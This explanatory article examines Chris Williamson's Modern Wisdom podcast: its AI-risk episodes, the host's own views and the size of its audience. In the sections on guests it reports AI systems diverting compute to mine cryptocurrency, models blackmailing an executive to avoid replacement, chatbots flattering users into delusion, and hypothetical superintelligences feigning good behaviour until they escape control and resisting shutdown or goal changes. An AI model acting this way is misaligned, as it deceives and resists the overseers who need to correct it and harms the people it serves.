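# Chris Williamson on AI risk and the reach of the Modern Wisdom podcast

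## The show, its host and its episodes on AI

Chris Williamson, born in Stockton-on-Tees in 1988, is an English podcaster who has hosted the interview show Modern Wisdom since 2018. He studied business and international marketing at Newcastle University, worked as a nightclub promoter and model, and appeared on the British dating shows Take Me Out (2012) and Love Island (2015). He says Love Island led to a period of introspection and made him want to create something that would change how people live.

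Most episodes of Williamson's *Modern Wisdom* are one long conversation with one guest. Episodes from late July to September 2025 give a fair idea of the show's range, with topics including falling birth rates, a drug treatment for alcohol dependence, the menstrual cycle, hypnosis, revenge, bodybuilding, UFOs and pickup culture. Of 23 episodes from that period, one was mainly about the risks of AI.

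"AI risk" covers harms from job loss and manipulation to human extinction, and guests on the show have worried about different ones. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's prospects. Clearer Thinking, another interview podcast, credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with pioneering the concept. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task, and alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. The AI doom argument is that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would be misaligned and would probably kill everyone. Someone can expect superintelligence and still reject that argument, for instance because they think alignment will be manageable.

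### The record of episodes

At least seven episodes have had AI and its dangers as their main subject.

| Date | Number | Guest | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 August 2021 | #364 | Stuart Russell, computer scientist | Superintelligent machines with the wrong goals |
| 6 July 2023 | #650 | Geoffrey Miller, evolutionary psychologist | Existential risk, machine consciousness |
| 29 June 2024 | #803 | Nick Bostrom, philosopher | Disaster, and life in a "solved" world |
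| 11 August 2025 | #979 | Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | Limits of current AI, job loss, rivalry with China |
| 25 October 2025 | #1011 | Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI researcher | Human extinction |
| 2 April 2026 | #1079 | Tristan Harris, technology ethicist | The race between companies, loss of economic power |
| 17 August 2026 | #1138 | Liv Boeree, Aric Floyd and Zack Kass | Debate on AI and society by 2040 |

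The Miller interview, Modern Wisdom's *How Dangerous Is The Threat Of AI To Humanity?* (2023), came out about seven months after ChatGPT. According to its show notes, it covers existential risk and whether large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, could become conscious just by becoming more powerful. Patel's conversation two years later was more about economics and politics. It covered why AI can do hard intellectual tasks but struggles with simple physical ones, what happens to white-collar jobs, and how an authoritarian government might use the technology.

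*Modern Wisdom* reached episode 1,166 on 22 October 2026, so the seven AI episodes in the table make up about 0.6 per cent of the total. This is a minimum, because the table may omit a few AI episodes and the subject also comes up in others, but even three times as many would be under 2 per cent. AI episodes have become more frequent, with four of the seven among the latest 188 episodes, roughly one in fifty, compared with three in the 978 before them.

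Deciding which episodes count as being about AI is partly a matter of judgement, and the table leaves out three borderline ones. Daniel Schmachtenberger, who works on preventing global catastrophes, was an early guest, but his episode, *Reality, Meaning & Self-Development* (#179), is about personal agency and how it fits into improving a civilisation. In August 2025, MacKenzie Price described a school where AI software helps pupils finish their core academic work in two hours a day. In early 2026, the writer Cal Newport discussed how AI affects attention and productivity.

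### Wrong goals and no second try

Russell, a professor at the University of California, wrote the textbook that students in many countries use to learn AI. Modern Wisdom (2021) begins its show notes for his episode, "The Terrifying Problem Of AI Control", by explaining that it is hard to program machines to do what people want, and that a mistake becomes grave if the machine is superintelligent and has nearly limitless resources.

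The notes direct listeners to Russell's book *Human Compatible*, which gives the full argument. Engineers usually give a machine a fixed objective and let it find the best way to achieve it. Nobody can write down everything people care about, so the objective always omits something, and a capable machine will sacrifice whatever is omitted if that helps it meet the objective. Russell's everyday example is social media feeds. An algorithm designed to maximise clicks can succeed by showing users what they like, but also by nudging them towards tastes that are easier to predict, even if no engineer intended this.

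Russell's remedy is to stop giving machines fixed objectives. A machine should aim at what people want while remaining unsure what that is, and learn from how people behave. If it were certain of its goal, it would have a reason to stop anyone from turning it off, because it can't achieve anything while off. A machine that is unsure can take an attempt to turn it off as evidence that it was about to do harm, which gives it a reason to allow the shutdown. Russell is therefore alarmed by how AI is currently designed but fairly hopeful about redesigning it.

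Yudkowsky, who has worked on alignment for more than two decades and published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares in 2025, is not hopeful. In the Modern Wisdom episode *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All* (2025), he starts from a more basic problem than Russell does, claiming that engineers cannot reliably give a modern system any chosen goal. Companies grow AI, as Yudkowsky puts it, instead of writing its behaviour line by line. Their engineers run a procedure, gradient descent, that adjusts an enormous number of internal values until the outputs improve, and nobody can read those values well enough to tell what goal the system has.

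Yudkowsky responded to the doubt that software can pursue goals by pointing to chatbots that have drawn users into delusions, according to quotations that an AI tool pulled from the transcript for *foyle's shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. When a friend tells the user to get some sleep, the chatbot explains why the friend is wrong. Yudkowsky did not claim to know whether the chatbot has a real preference, but its behavior looks like one from the outside, as a thermostat's does when it keeps a room at one temperature.

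Yudkowsky also thinks humans are badly placed to guess what a superintelligence could do. They are in the position of an Aztec who sees a ship larger than his people could build, and who would be unwise to assume that the strangers' weapons are familiar. He expects a superintelligence to behave well while it runs in human data centres, where people could switch it off, and to work meanwhile towards infrastructure of its own.

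After that it needs no malice to kill everyone. Yudkowsky gave three routes:

- People die as a side effect, for example because self-replicating factories overheat the planet.
- The AI uses people, and everything else organic, as fuel or raw material.
- It removes people because they might launch nuclear weapons or build a rival superintelligence.

Yudkowsky said that most humans wish orangutans no harm but clear their forests for palm oil anyway. He once believed that a smart enough AI would figure out the right thing to do and do it. He now sees no rule linking intelligence to benevolence, and he expects an AI with other goals to refuse any change that would make it share our goals.

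The last step in Yudkowsky's argument is that humanity won't get to retry. People learned from the crashes of early aviators, but a failed superintelligence would leave nobody to learn from the mistake. He grants that researchers could solve alignment with unlimited attempts, but argues that capabilities are advancing far faster than alignment work, so the first attempt that matters will come too early.

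Shortform, a company that publishes summaries of books and podcasts, lists several objections alongside its summary of Williamson's *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All* (2025). The most serious is that alignment might improve gradually and need not be perfect the first time, since companies can correct today's systems repeatedly. Yudkowsky replies that today's methods barely work even on weak systems, and that the only reason those systems haven't killed us is that they aren't able to. The disagreement is over how far lessons from weak systems apply to strong ones, which is hard to settle in advance because nobody can safely run the decisive test.

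Yudkowsky argued that no one should try to build superintelligence, because no one can count on surviving the attempt and there would be no second try. He called for an international treaty, including the United States and China, to stop the escalation of AI capabilities. As a precedent, he cited nuclear war, which he argued leaders avoided because they understood that they would die in it too. He said voters can help by telling their representatives that it is acceptable to talk about extinction. He would not predict when superintelligence will arrive, and pointed out that scientists have often misjudged how near a breakthrough was. But he was firm that if anyone builds it "using anything remotely like current methods, everyone will die."

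### The race between companies

Russell and Yudkowsky explained why a superintelligence might be dangerous. Harris talked more about why companies build it anyway, and what could go wrong even if it obeyed. He was a design ethicist at Google in 2012 and 2013, became widely known through the documentary *The Social Dilemma*, and co-founded the non-profit Center for Humane Technology. He said that people inside the major AI labs called him in January 2023 to tell him the race between the labs was out of control.

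Harris explained the race between AI labs with the example of autoplaying video, according to the machine transcript in StationLM's *AI Expert Warns* (2026). A social media company that drops autoplay loses users to one that keeps it, so every company keeps it, even if its designers dislike the result. An AI lab that slows down for safety likewise loses customers, investors and its place in policy discussions. Harris applied this even to Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, which presents itself as the safety-minded lab. He argued that if Anthropic falls behind, its commitment to safety will no longer have any effect.

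From there he moved to economics:

1. AI companies have taken on so much money that, in Harris's view, only replacing human labour across the whole economy would justify it. Helping workers do their jobs better would not be enough.
2. As replacement proceeds, more of a country's income comes from data centres and less from people.
3. Governments then have less reason to pay for schools and health care. Harris took this step from an essay by Luke Drago on the "intelligence curse", modelled on the resource curse, in which a state that lives off oil neglects its population.
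4. Wealth gathers in about five companies, and citizens whose work and taxes nobody needs lose their political voice as well.

Harris also described what he called gradual disempowerment. A board replaces its chief executive with an AI that performs better on narrow measures, an army does the same with its strategists, and each replacement looks sensible on its own. Eventually, systems nobody understands make most decisions. This can happen without any AI rebelling, and Harris described it as the best case, in which the AI is aligned.

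Harris acknowledged a gap in his economic argument. When Williamson asked who would buy the products once nobody had an income, Harris said he did not know and doubted that anyone did. Shortform's objections to Williamson's *AI Expert Warns* (2026) include the standard economic ones, that automation has tended to create new kinds of work and that governments can tax and redistribute. Harris is sceptical of redistribution, especially across borders. He asked why a handful of American companies would support the Philippines if AI wiped out its customer-service jobs. But the resource curse is a tendency among states, with exceptions, and Harris offered little evidence that democracies would follow the bad examples.

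Harris also thinks people are already losing control of AI. He cited a paper from the Chinese company Alibaba, whose researchers found that a system in training had diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. He also cited an Anthropic experiment in which a model read an invented company's emails, learned that an executive who was having an affair planned to replace it, and resorted to blackmail. Harris said leading models did this 79 to 96 per cent of the time, but researchers constructed the scenario, so those rates are weak evidence of how often a model would do this in ordinary use. The Alibaba case is in one way stronger evidence, because nobody had set it up.

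Like Yudkowsky, Harris takes arms control as a model, but he says more about how inspectors would check compliance. They could track advanced chips through the supply chain, monitor large-scale computing and watch the electricity use of data centres. He also wants public pressure, and sees smartphone-free schools as an early sign of it.

Boeree and Floyd discussed the race again in Williamson's *AI DEBATE* (August 2026). Boeree called it a "Moloch trap", a contest in which each player acts sensibly but all end up worse off. She noted that the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's weapons while still enemies. Floyd argued that societies already spend heavily to prevent unlikely catastrophes such as nuclear accidents, so even a few per cent chance of catastrophe would justify action on AI.

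### If things go well

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to bring the danger of AI to public attention. He discussed *Deep Utopia*, his book about what happens if AI goes well, in Williamson's 2024 episode *Are We Headed For AI Utopia Or Disaster?* He said that he was both optimistic and pessimistic, and that people's views on AI often reflect personality more than evidence. He divided the task ahead into three problems: alignment, governance (keeping people from using AI for war and oppression), and how to treat digital minds that might be able to suffer. For the last, he suggested small practical steps, such as saving advanced systems to disk and not training them to deny that they have moral status.

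If humanity solves all three problems, the result would be what the show notes to Modern Wisdom's *Are We Headed For AI Utopia Or Disaster?* call "a perfectly solved world". Bostrom's worry about such a world is philosophical. Machines would do the work and could take over many pastimes too. Technology that acts on the brain could abolish the feeling of boredom, yet there may still be a shortage of things worth being interested in. Bostrom thought that pleasure, the appreciation of beauty and perhaps religion would survive, and that people could give themselves purposes as players do in a game, by accepting arbitrary goals and limits.

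Some scarcity would remain. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume of space a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time, and a population that keeps growing exponentially must eventually outgrow it. Someone would have to limit the number of new beings, or welfare would fall.

Bostrom's views on policy differed greatly from Yudkowsky's. He thought a permanent ban on AI was both unlikely and undesirable, because the benefits could be enormous. He favoured caution in the final stages before superintelligence, perhaps with a temporary pause agreed between the leading labs. He also thought a gradual approach would make it easier to steer AI through politics.

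### Guests who doubt the danger

Russell, Yudkowsky and Harris came on mainly to warn about AI, and the notes for Miller's episode also focus on the dangers. Bostrom and Patel are harder to place. Kass, one of three speakers in the 2026 debate, is the clearest optimist on the list. His speakers' agency, BigSpeak, describes him as "an avowed AI optimist" in *Tune in to Modern Wisdom to Catch AI Expert Zack Kass* (2026). Kass told Williamson that governments should push AI into hospitals, schools and housing until the essentials of life become cheap, and that people would warm to the technology once they saw such gains. This case for spreading the benefits does little to answer the doom argument, since cheap housing has no bearing on whether a superintelligence would share human goals. Kass also had worries, including chatbots that flatter users and indulge their worst decisions.

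None of the seven episodes was a full interview with someone whose main claim was that AI is unlikely to cause extinction. Two people who might have made that case have been on the show to talk about other things. The physicist David Deutsch argues in *David Deutsch on AGI, Alignment and Existential Risk*, an interview on another podcast, that human-level AI would pose no greater risk than humans do. He was Williamson's guest on 17 October 2026 (#1164), and the published description of that conversation mentions optimism, human potential and the nature of knowledge, but not AI. The psychologist Steven Pinker discussed AI and the probability of doom with Deutsch on Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. He has also been on Modern Wisdom, but there is no sign that AI came up there.

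## What Williamson has said about AI risk in his own voice

Williamson was following the debate about AI risk before he had a podcast. He told Harris in April 2026 that he had been interested in AI safety since 2017 or 2018, and that Harris had done a lot to get him interested. In 2017 he listened to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as an audiobook because, he said, reading it would have been harder. According to StationLM's transcript, he then went on to the Future of Humanity Institute (the Oxford research group that Bostrom founded), the philosopher William MacAskill, Yudkowsky, the forum LessWrong and the blogger Scott Alexander.

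That makes him better read on the subject than most interviewers, but it doesn't show that he agrees with any of these people. His remarks to guests don't always reflect his own views either, because a host may ask questions he already knows the answer to, raise objections he thinks are weak, or restate the guest's position to check that he has understood it. Only what Williamson asserts as his own view is good evidence of his stance. The transcript of the Harris interview has no speaker labels, but it's usually clear from the replies who is talking.

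### How he interviews

In a listener Q&A episode in April 2024, transcribed in Castmagic's *2M Q&A*, Williamson answered a question about how he handles strong disagreement with a guest. He said he takes no joy in it, and that if a guest flounders over a hard question for five or ten seconds, he wants to throw in a lifebuoy. He had tried to resist that urge with Abigail Shrier, who wrote *Bad Therapy*, when he pressed her on statistics and on whether certain studies replicate. But he called himself a people pleaser and "very much a white belt" at being disagreeable.

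Another listener asked whether Williamson's guests support his worldview more than they challenge it. He thought they probably do, since he invites people he expects to get on with. He said he was trying to book more guests who would disagree with him.

When Williamson doesn't challenge an alarming claim, that is weak evidence that he believes it. His objections deserve more weight than those of a host who enjoys arguing, because he finds it harder to object.

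He also guards against preparing too much. In a November 2022 interview with Creator Science, he said he first thought his job was to get information out of a guest as efficiently as possible, but had come to see himself as a "vibe architect" who creates an experience out of stories and anecdotes. He listens to guests beforehand at normal speed to learn the rhythm of their speech. He doesn't want to know every answer in advance, because he can't act surprised. This probably makes his reactions genuine, but it can leave him without enough detail to question a technical claim. Williamson apparently hadn't heard of Anthropic's blackmail experiment when Harris brought it up as something a lot of people had heard about.

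His choice of subjects is personal too. "My obligation is only ever to my own curiosity," he said in the 2024 episode. He was thinking about emotions at the time, so listeners would learn about emotions, and he gave AI as an example of a subject they would hear about if he got into it. When a listener asked in the same episode whether society was finished, Williamson said no, because humans are extraordinarily adaptable, and described himself as generally hopeful on cultural questions. He wasn't talking about AI, but his later alarm about it doesn't seem to come from general pessimism.

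### The Yudkowsky interview and the "daisy field"

Williamson's October 2025 conversation with Yudkowsky starts from the claim that superhuman AI would mean extinction. According to Modern Wisdom's outline of the episode, roughly the first half-hour covers how that would happen and why there would be no second attempt. They turn to timelines at about 55 minutes, the motives of AI companies at a little over an hour, and the proposal to stop building at 78 minutes.

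The part about motives suggests that many experts are less worried than Yudkowsky because people whose income depends on AI find it easy to believe they are doing no harm, as the sellers of cigarettes and leaded petrol did. That may be true of some of them, but it doesn't address the technical reasons experts give for being less worried. The outline doesn't separate what the host said from what the guest said, so it doesn't show whether Williamson accepted this explanation.

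Williamson may have said one striking line from the episode, which describes everybody dancing through a daisy field, delighted with the personal coach in their pocket, with a huge cliff at the far end. The line appears in a list of quotations that an AI tool pulled from the transcript, but the list doesn't name the speaker. The natural assumption is that Yudkowsky said it, since most of the other quotations are his and he likes this sort of parable.

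But there are two reasons to think it was Williamson. A coach who listens to your psychological problems is the kind of example you would expect from the host of a self-improvement show, and six months later Williamson put much the same idea to Harris. He said that climate change and smallpox come with early warnings, such as smoke, rising seas or small outbreaks, whereas AI might improve efficiency, quality of life and economic output until "it falls off a cliff". He asked whether that made AI a unique kind of existential risk. Harris said it did, and recalled the physicist Max Tegmark saying that the view gets better and better right before you go off the cliff.

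The image was already going around, and Williamson could have picked it up from Tegmark, or from Yudkowsky during the interview. Williamson seems the likelier speaker, but the resemblance doesn't establish that he said it. Even if he did, he may have been putting Yudkowsky's argument into a form his listeners would remember. The line is therefore weak evidence of what he believes.

### What he asserted to Harris

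The Harris interview is a better guide because Williamson said a good deal in it himself. He began gently by asking how Harris came to think about the problems of AI, and let him answer at length. When Harris got to companies that hope to build a god, Williamson joked that he had found out who the bad guy was but had no idea how he got there.

Williamson expressed alarm most clearly about the Alibaba system that mined cryptocurrency. He called the story terrifying before Harris had explained it. At the end of their conversation, he told Harris, "You're terrifying, but I'm glad that you're in the world."

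He also argued that science fiction has led people to dismiss the danger of AI, much as a mild pandemic leaves people sceptical about the next serious one. In his view, the films taught people to hear any real warning as a plot they had seen before. This complaint makes sense only if he thinks the danger is real and people are failing to take it seriously.

He was harshest about Anthropic. He said its incentives are exactly the same as everyone else's and called its safety-minded image "window dressing on the top of a burning house". He also cited a suggestion, which he attributed to Scott Alexander, that Anthropic is the AI company most likely to be the Antichrist, because the Antichrist would present itself as being on the people's side. Harris agreed that nobody should assume the world is safe if Anthropic wins.

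Later, while explaining that AI executives have little time for anything but the race, Williamson mentioned that "OpenAI is a partner on this show" and that he had spoken to its chief executive, Sam Altman, twice. "Partner" presumably means sponsor. Listeners might want to bear in mind that his harshest remark about a company was aimed at OpenAI's main rival. But he also said "everybody else", which includes OpenAI, and he gave two hours to a guest who attacked OpenAI by name.

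Williamson also thought that few people find AI a net negative in their own lives, whereas many feel worse after two hours of scrolling through social media. He keeps social media off his main phone and feels better for it, but he would not give up ChatGPT, which he finds very useful. He argued that a campaign to quit AI would fail where a campaign to quit social media might work, because people would be giving up help with repairing a car or understanding their medical results.

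He came closest to proposing a policy when he discussed incentives. He said that users enjoy the products, companies make money from them and countries fear falling behind, so every incentive points the same way. Change therefore "has to come top down", from a global movement that stands above companies and governments. The speaker is almost certainly Williamson, but he may have been summarizing Harris, who had spent much of the interview arguing for such a movement, as much as advocating it himself. Williamson did not say what the movement should ask for.

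He gave Harris no probability of catastrophe and no date for superintelligence, and he didn't endorse a ban, a pause or any particular treaty.

### What he asked, and what he let pass

Williamson's best objections were to the remedies. He asked how anyone would enforce a worldwide agreement to stop. He contrasted AI with machines that make DNA to order. Trying to make smallpox on one of those machines sets off an alarm, he said, but someone can take an AI model and build on it privately. He noted that the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to need much less computing power for training than its rivals, and wondered whether a processor the size of the studio might one day be enough to start a human-level AI.

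Harris answered with a general point about the wisdom that powerful technologies demand, which was not what Williamson had asked. Williamson later tried again, asking what would stop a country from signing an agreement, slowing everyone else down and carrying on in secret.

This time he got a proper answer from Harris, who said that controlling nuclear weapons looked impossible in 1945, and that people then spent decades inventing the satellites, seismic sensors and inspections that made it feasible. Williamson suggested that inspectors might look for the heat that large data centres give off and the electricity they use. Harris agreed, but admitted that the need for large clusters of chips could change. Williamson's first objection therefore remains unanswered, because inspectors who look for large data centres will not find a small one.

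Williamson also worried about what enforcement might become. He asked Harris to choose between a totalitarian world and the possible destruction of humanity, a dilemma Harris recognised from Bostrom's work. Harris said he wanted a narrow path that avoided both. Williamson replied that people who gain most of the power almost never give it back.

Williamson asked Harris whether, if he could coordinate everyone, he would stop all model development so that safety could catch up. Harris said that the people building AI would prefer that. Williamson pressed him on what he himself would do, and Harris said he would stop it, but worried about sounding like "some kind of safety nutter". Williamson didn't say what he would do in Harris's place.

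He was more willing to correct Harris on matters of fact. Harris cited a clip in which the investor Peter Thiel hesitates when asked whether the human race should survive. Williamson said the hesitation made complete sense in context, because Thiel had been talking about suffering. They played the clip from a couple of minutes earlier, and Williamson conceded that it didn't look great and that he might have misremembered. He also queried Harris's claim that Meta was building a data centre the size of Manhattan. Someone then read out a figure of four times the size of Central Park. That is less than a quarter of Manhattan's area.

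Only one of Williamson's questions was about whether the danger is near. He thought large language models might be levelling off, and asked whether they could lead to human-level AI or whether that would take a new design. Harris said others were far better qualified to answer, then pointed out that AI was already writing 90 per cent of the code at Anthropic, and Williamson didn't pursue the matter.

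Harris said that spending on making AI more powerful exceeds spending on making it safe by 2,000 to one, an estimate he credited to Russell, and that companies planned to have AI improving itself within twelve months. Williamson didn't ask how the ratio was estimated or which companies had announced such a plan. He also didn't ask how well the staged blackmail test predicts ordinary behaviour.

He could be just as uncritical of his own material. He said scientists had "just proved" that models can rot their own brains, citing a study in which researchers trained language models on viral social media posts. He said the models' reasoning scores fell by 23 per cent and that retraining on better data did not fully repair the damage. Neither man asked how large the models were or whether any company trains its models that way.

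Much of the rest was Williamson restating other people's views, which is easy to mistake for agreement in a short clip. He explained clearly why a government might neglect its citizens once data centres earn its revenue, but he introduced the point with "Your position is that". He used "What you're suggesting" when he restated Harris's idea that humanity could lose control even if AI does what it is told.

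### Titles, clips and clickbait

Williamson learned about hype as a club promoter. He told Creator Science that every club night is people getting drunk in a room to music, so a promoter can compete only on branding and anticipation. He brought this approach to podcasting, with countdowns and teaser campaigns for his biggest guests. He quoted the YouTuber Ali Abdaal, who says clickbait is bad only if you don't deliver what you promised. Williamson thought Abdaal might be exaggerating a little, but agreed that excitement is fine if it is roughly in proportion to what follows.

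In Williamson's view, a good title "opens a loop" by raising a question that people have to watch the video to answer. He also valued clips, partly because he thought a host who keeps looking for the most clickable part of a conversation learns to hold conversations with more such parts. If he is right, looking for clips influences what he asks as well as how he packages the answers.

*Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All* passes his test, since Yudkowsky argued exactly that for an hour and a half. The words are the subtitle of his book with Soares, according to the notes to *Nate Soares on Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All* (2025), an interview on another podcast. The title describes Yudkowsky's case fairly but doesn't indicate that anyone disputes it. The earlier Miller and Bostrom episodes both had questions as titles.

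The Harris title, *AI Expert Warns: "This Is The Last Mistake We'll Ever Make"*, fits its interview less closely. It adapts a line from the trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary that Harris had helped bring about and was promoting. In the trailer, the line follows a hopeful one, that there is a way through if people can be the most mature version of themselves. Harris said early in the interview that he didn't want to be a speaker of doom, and he repeatedly said that none of this is inevitable. He spent much of the interview on lost jobs and lost political power, which would be terrible but which people would survive. "AI expert" is also a generous label, since Harris described his field as the effect of technology on society.

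### Alarmed, curious or chasing viewers

The evidence that the framing follows the audience is mostly these titles and Williamson's frankness about hype. The show takes the most frightening sentence a guest offers and puts it at the top. Appealing to the audience explains the packaging better than it explains the choice of subject. Williamson was interested in AI risk in 2017, when, as he recalled to Harris, the talk around *Superintelligence* was partly about how to raise the subject without your friends mocking you. He gave Russell a full episode more than a year before ChatGPT. In 2024 he said that working backwards from what the algorithm promotes is a broken way to make a show, and that he would have carried on if nobody had listened (full answer on Castmagic). A host who mainly wanted clicks from AI doom would surely have made more than a handful of episodes about it in eight years.

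He seems more like a curious interviewer with no settled view. He follows his interests from month to month, prefers harmony to argument, and has interviewed optimists as well as pessimists. He also uses ChatGPT happily. With Harris, he asked about a pause and about how long we have, but didn't answer either question himself. If he had fully accepted Yudkowsky's argument, he might have been expected to say so at some point in two hours on the same subject.

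But his assertions to Harris don't sound neutral. The Alibaba story frightened him, he thought films had numbed people to a real threat, and he compared a leading AI company to a burning house. Apart from asking about language models levelling off, he mainly doubted whether any remedy could work, and people don't usually worry about enforcing a moratorium on something they think is harmless. He probably shares much of the alarm, particularly about companies racing each other and systems acting on their own. However, he never told Harris that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone, which is the AI doom argument itself.

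## How large the audience is

Williamson's YouTube channel had 4.51 million subscribers and about 1.32 billion views on 14 November 2026, according to Everything-PR's *Chris Williamson PR* (2026), a trade-site profile that takes both numbers from the analytics company vidIQ. Joe Rogan's channel had 21.2 million subscribers the same month, according to Podnews' *Figuring Out with Raj Shamani becomes first podcast in the world* (2026), so Williamson's had about a fifth as many. Modern Wisdom is clearly a very large show, but its subscriber and view totals don't count individual people or show how many people have heard an episode about AI risk.

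### Subscribers, views, downloads and listeners

A subscriber is a YouTube account that follows the channel. Subscribing is free and lasts until cancelled, so the total includes people who lost interest years ago. It also leaves out regular viewers who never subscribed. A view is one counted play of a video, which may be a two-hour interview or a one-minute clip. A download is one request for an audio file. Podcast apps often make these requests automatically, so a downloaded episode may never be played. The monthly listener figure is meant to count people, but outsiders can't count them directly, so podcast directories estimate the number, often without explaining how.

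Adding subscribers, views, downloads and monthly listeners together can count the same person several times. Suppose someone subscribes on YouTube, watches two clips from the Yudkowsky interview, starts the full video and finishes it as audio. The channel gains one subscriber and three views, the podcast gains one download, and a directory might count one monthly listener, for a total of six.

The totals also cover different periods. A monthly figure covers only one month, while views and downloads accumulate over the life of the show. Cumulative totals can still fall. vidIQ's *YouTube Top Charts* (2025) shows the channel losing about 2.7 million views on 21 September 2025. YouTube may have removed plays it considered invalid, or Williamson may have taken a video down.

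### Growth since 2021

The download figures come from press profiles and interviews, and presumably originated with Williamson. In December 2021, Practical Ecommerce's *'Modern Wisdom' Is a Media Sensation* reported 30 million downloads. In October 2022, the BBC's *Chris Williamson* reported more than 80 million. An undated Podcast.co profile, evidently from the show's early years, reported 1.3 million. The YouTube figures are more reliable, because a channel's counts are public and vidIQ logs them daily.

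| Date | Downloads | YouTube subscribers | YouTube views | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | 30 million | – | – | Practical Ecommerce |
| July 2022 | – | 400,000 | – | BBC |
| October 2022 | Over 80 million | 525,000 | – | BBC |
| 23 November 2022 | Over 70 million | 600,000 or 700,000 | – | Creator Science |
| April 2024 | – | 2 million | – | Castmagic |
| 11 October 2025 | – | 3.89 million | 1.017 billion | vidIQ |
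| 1 January 2026 | – | 4 million | – | Everything-PR |
| 14 November 2026 | – | 4.51 million | 1.32 billion | Everything-PR |

The dates for 2 million and 4 million are when Williamson marked those milestones with a listener Q&A, so the channel may have reached them a little earlier.

The download total appears to fall in late 2022, but a running total can't fall. Both figures are round numbers given as "more than", and one may be out of date. They may also count different things, since Williamson tends to talk about "plays" without separating audio from video. He told Creator Science that the show was getting 10 million plays a month. In the introduction, the interviewer said he had more than 700,000 subscribers, but Williamson said about 600,000 during the conversation. His figure fits the BBC's better, and the interviewer may have recorded the introduction some weeks later.

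The channel's subscriber growth slowed from roughly 105,000 a month between April 2024 and October 2025 to about 47,000 a month in the following thirteen months. Daily views rose, however, from around 630,000 in the four weeks to 11 October 2025, excluding the September correction, to an average of about 760,000 from then until mid-November 2026.

### What the averages hide

Thirty million downloads over 400 episodes is an average of 75,000 each, but a typical episode probably had fewer. If ten episodes had reached a million each, the other 390 would have averaged about 51,000. Williamson's account of how the show grew suggests that a few episodes did draw far more downloads than the rest. He said that new listeners arrived when a famous guest shared an episode, but that a share from an ordinary guest made no discernible difference.

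Average views per video on the YouTube channel are even less informative. As of October 2025, the channel had about 3,750 videos, averaging about 271,000 views each. But Modern Wisdom had published only about a thousand episodes by then, so nearly three-quarters of the videos were something else, mostly clips and Shorts (YouTube's format for brief vertical videos). In late 2022, Williamson was releasing three episodes and three clips a week and a Short every day. He had decided against a separate channel for clips. He thought other podcasters had created theirs only after becoming successful.

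The 1.32 billion views therefore include both people who watched Harris for two hours and people who saw half a minute of him while scrolling. Williamson estimated from experience that a Short with 2 million plays might bring in 1,000 subscribers, and an ordinary clip with the same number of plays about 20,000. His figures are four years old, but a twentyfold gap is still a good reason not to treat a million views of a Short about AI as a million people hearing the argument.

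### A billion downloads, or 183,300 listeners

The largest figure claimed for the show, more than a billion downloads, comes from an interview in The Times. The show's YouTube channel had also passed a billion views by 12 September 2025, so someone may have confused the two figures, or the download figure may combine audio and video.

The show could have a billion downloads separate from its billion on YouTube. To grow from the 80 million downloads the BBC reported in October 2022 to a billion by August 2026, when the claim was already circulating, it would have needed about 20 million a month. That is four times its 2022 pace, but its YouTube subscribers grew more than eightfold over roughly the same period. However, the show releases about 13 episodes a month, so 20 million downloads would mean around 1.5 million for each new episode, including downloads of old ones. That is twenty times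 the 2021 average. The claim could be true, but without a breakdown by platform, there isn't enough evidence to add it to the YouTube total.

At the other extreme, the directory Million Podcasts puts Williamson's audience at 183,300 listeners a month and gives no method. If that were his whole audience, even the 10 million monthly plays he reported in 2022, when his following was far smaller, would come to 55 plays per listener. The podcast database Rephonic shows 42,300 ratings for the show, nearly a quarter of the supposed monthly audience. Ratings build up over years, but few listeners leave one.

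The directory has other problems. It lists 1,782 episodes since May 2019, but the show began in 2018, and Rephonic counted 1,088 episodes at about the time of that listing. The directory's audience estimate may cover only part of the audio audience, and it is much too low as a figure for the whole show.

### Eighth in the world on Spotify

When Williamson marked 4 million subscribers, he also said that Modern Wisdom was the eighth biggest podcast in the world on Spotify. Spotify's *The Top Artists, Songs, Albums, Podcasts, and Audiobooks of 2025* (2025) confirms this. *Spotify Wrapped 2026 Results Revealed* (Stern, 2026) reports that Spotify released its next rankings on 2 December 2026, so the eighth-place ranking is now a year old.

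Podnews' *Spotify Wrapped* (2025) points to a methodology note suggesting that Spotify ranks podcasts by total minutes listened, so "biggest" may not mean the most listeners. Bowie (2025), in *Spotify's Top 50 UK Podcasts*, read the note the same way and wondered whether the method favours longer shows. That method should help Modern Wisdom, whose episodes average 87 minutes according to Million Podcasts. One person who finishes an 87-minute episode adds about as much to the total as three people who each finish a half-hour programme.

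Modern Wisdom places lower when shows are ranked by number of listeners. It was 11th on Spotify's British list for 2025 but outside the top twenty in Edison Research's *The Top 25 Podcasts in the UK for Q2 2026* (2026), which ranks shows by weekly reach among podcast listeners aged 15 and over. The two lists cover different periods, and Spotify users may have different tastes from podcast listeners in general. But the gap is what one would expect if the show has fewer listeners than its total listening time would suggest, and they stay for a long time. Such an audience may be better for a difficult argument about AI than a larger one that leaves after ten minutes.

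### Who listens

There is little public information about the age or sex of Modern Wisdom's listeners. Rephonic sells estimates of both, along with country, income and political leaning, but describes its data as "predictive", so the estimates presumably come from a model and not from asking listeners. Million Podcasts lists audience types for the show, including chief executives, parents, theologians and college sports fans, but the list is close to useless because it gives no proportions.

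Modern Wisdom's listeners may be mostly young men, as its episodes on bodybuilding, masculinity and pickup culture suggest. But a show's topics are weak evidence of who listens to it, and other episodes have covered the menstrual cycle and young women's mental health. Rephonic's list of shows with a similar audience is slightly better evidence. It includes *The Diary of a CEO*, *Huberman Lab*, *The Rich Roll Podcast*, Tom Bilyeu's *Impact Theory* and Alex Hormozi's *The Game*, which are mainly about health, business and self-improvement. If the overlap is real, many of the people who heard Yudkowsky on Modern Wisdom probably weren't looking for a discussion of AI.

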